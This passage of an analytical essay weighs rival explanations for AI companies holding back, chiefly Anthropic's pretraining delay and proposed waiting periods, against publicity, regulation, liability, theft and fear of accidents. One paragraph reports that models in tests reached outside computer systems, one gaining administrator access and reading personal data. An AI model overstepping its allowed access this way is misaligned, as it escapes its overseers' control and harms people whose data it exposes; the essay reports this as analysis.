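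The draft is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic thought Congress might pass, but not necessarily of what Anthropic wanted. A company that wants a strong law may still propose a weak one because it has some chance of passing. Anthropic's November proposal will be a more convincing signal if the company puts the waiting period into a bill and keeps supporting it when legislators begin to bargain.

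### Other reasons to hold back

A company that felt bound by a norm would hold back even when nobody was watching, and even when no accident or commercial advantage gave it another reason to. It would also expect other companies to do the same. Five other explanations predict much of the same restraint, but each also predicts something that feeling bound by a norm doesn't.

If the motive is *publicity*, companies should announce restraint when attention is most valuable and choose measures that sound bigger than they are. Anthropic has a strong motive to seek publicity, since safety is central to its brand, as Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* observes. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings beside its launches and fundraising, and finds that they repeatedly fall close together. But many would do so by chance at a company this busy. If it had fifteen launches and financial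 events scattered at random over a year, about 59% of days would be within ten days of one of them. Publicity also fits the order of events poorly. Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay among the risks in its prospectus, and it was slow to advertise what the Mythos delay had cost.

A company hoping for *favourable regulation* would adopt cheap measures that it could easily comply with, then ask Congress to impose them on everyone. The 14-day wait fits this well. Some requirements of the safety laws in California and New York apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups say the laws still burden them. Anthropic can bear testing and waiting periods more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up. But the longer wait that Amodei proposes would most hinder companies, such as Anthropic, that use their newest models to build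 the next ones.

*Legal liability* should make a company careful about foreseeable harm, but also about what it admits. Anthropic told investors that others could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the same filing, it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law rewards companies for disclosing such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of conscience. But Amodei argues that complying with a safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits, which he probably wouldn't do if liability were the main motive.

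*Theft* is the strongest rival explanation of the pretraining delay, and the one Anthropic gave first. Any company with a valuable secret would secure it before making it more valuable. The prospectus mentions state-sponsored hackers and spies who might get jobs at the company under false identities. If theft explains the delay, training should start as soon as the weights are secure, even if alignment has not improved. Theft doesn't explain the 14-day wait, or why Anthropic exempted safety research from it. Theft also matters to a company that sincerely fears a worse builder, because a thief could use the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

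That leaves *fear of accidents*, which fits the most evidence. It predicts that companies will hold back after an incident, restrict whatever went wrong and resume once they have fixed it. OpenAI's pauses followed that pattern closely, and so did Anthropic's in the summer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the prospectus also disclosed that four Anthropic models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. Amodei says no incident caused the pretraining delay, but a series of accidents may make people more cautious even if they don't blame any single one.

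Fear of accidents can even explain why a company wants its rivals to slow down. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' caution, and might press them to be careful even if it doesn't think carelessness is wrong.

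The fear and the norm are also hard to separate because one can produce the other. OpenAI's researchers may have objected to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra only because it might fail, which would be technical advice, or because they thought a company had no right to release it in that state, which would be enforcing a duty of care. Once the accidents stopped, a company that was only frightened would go back to its old pace, while one that felt bound by a norm would keep its waiting periods and expect its rivals to adopt them.
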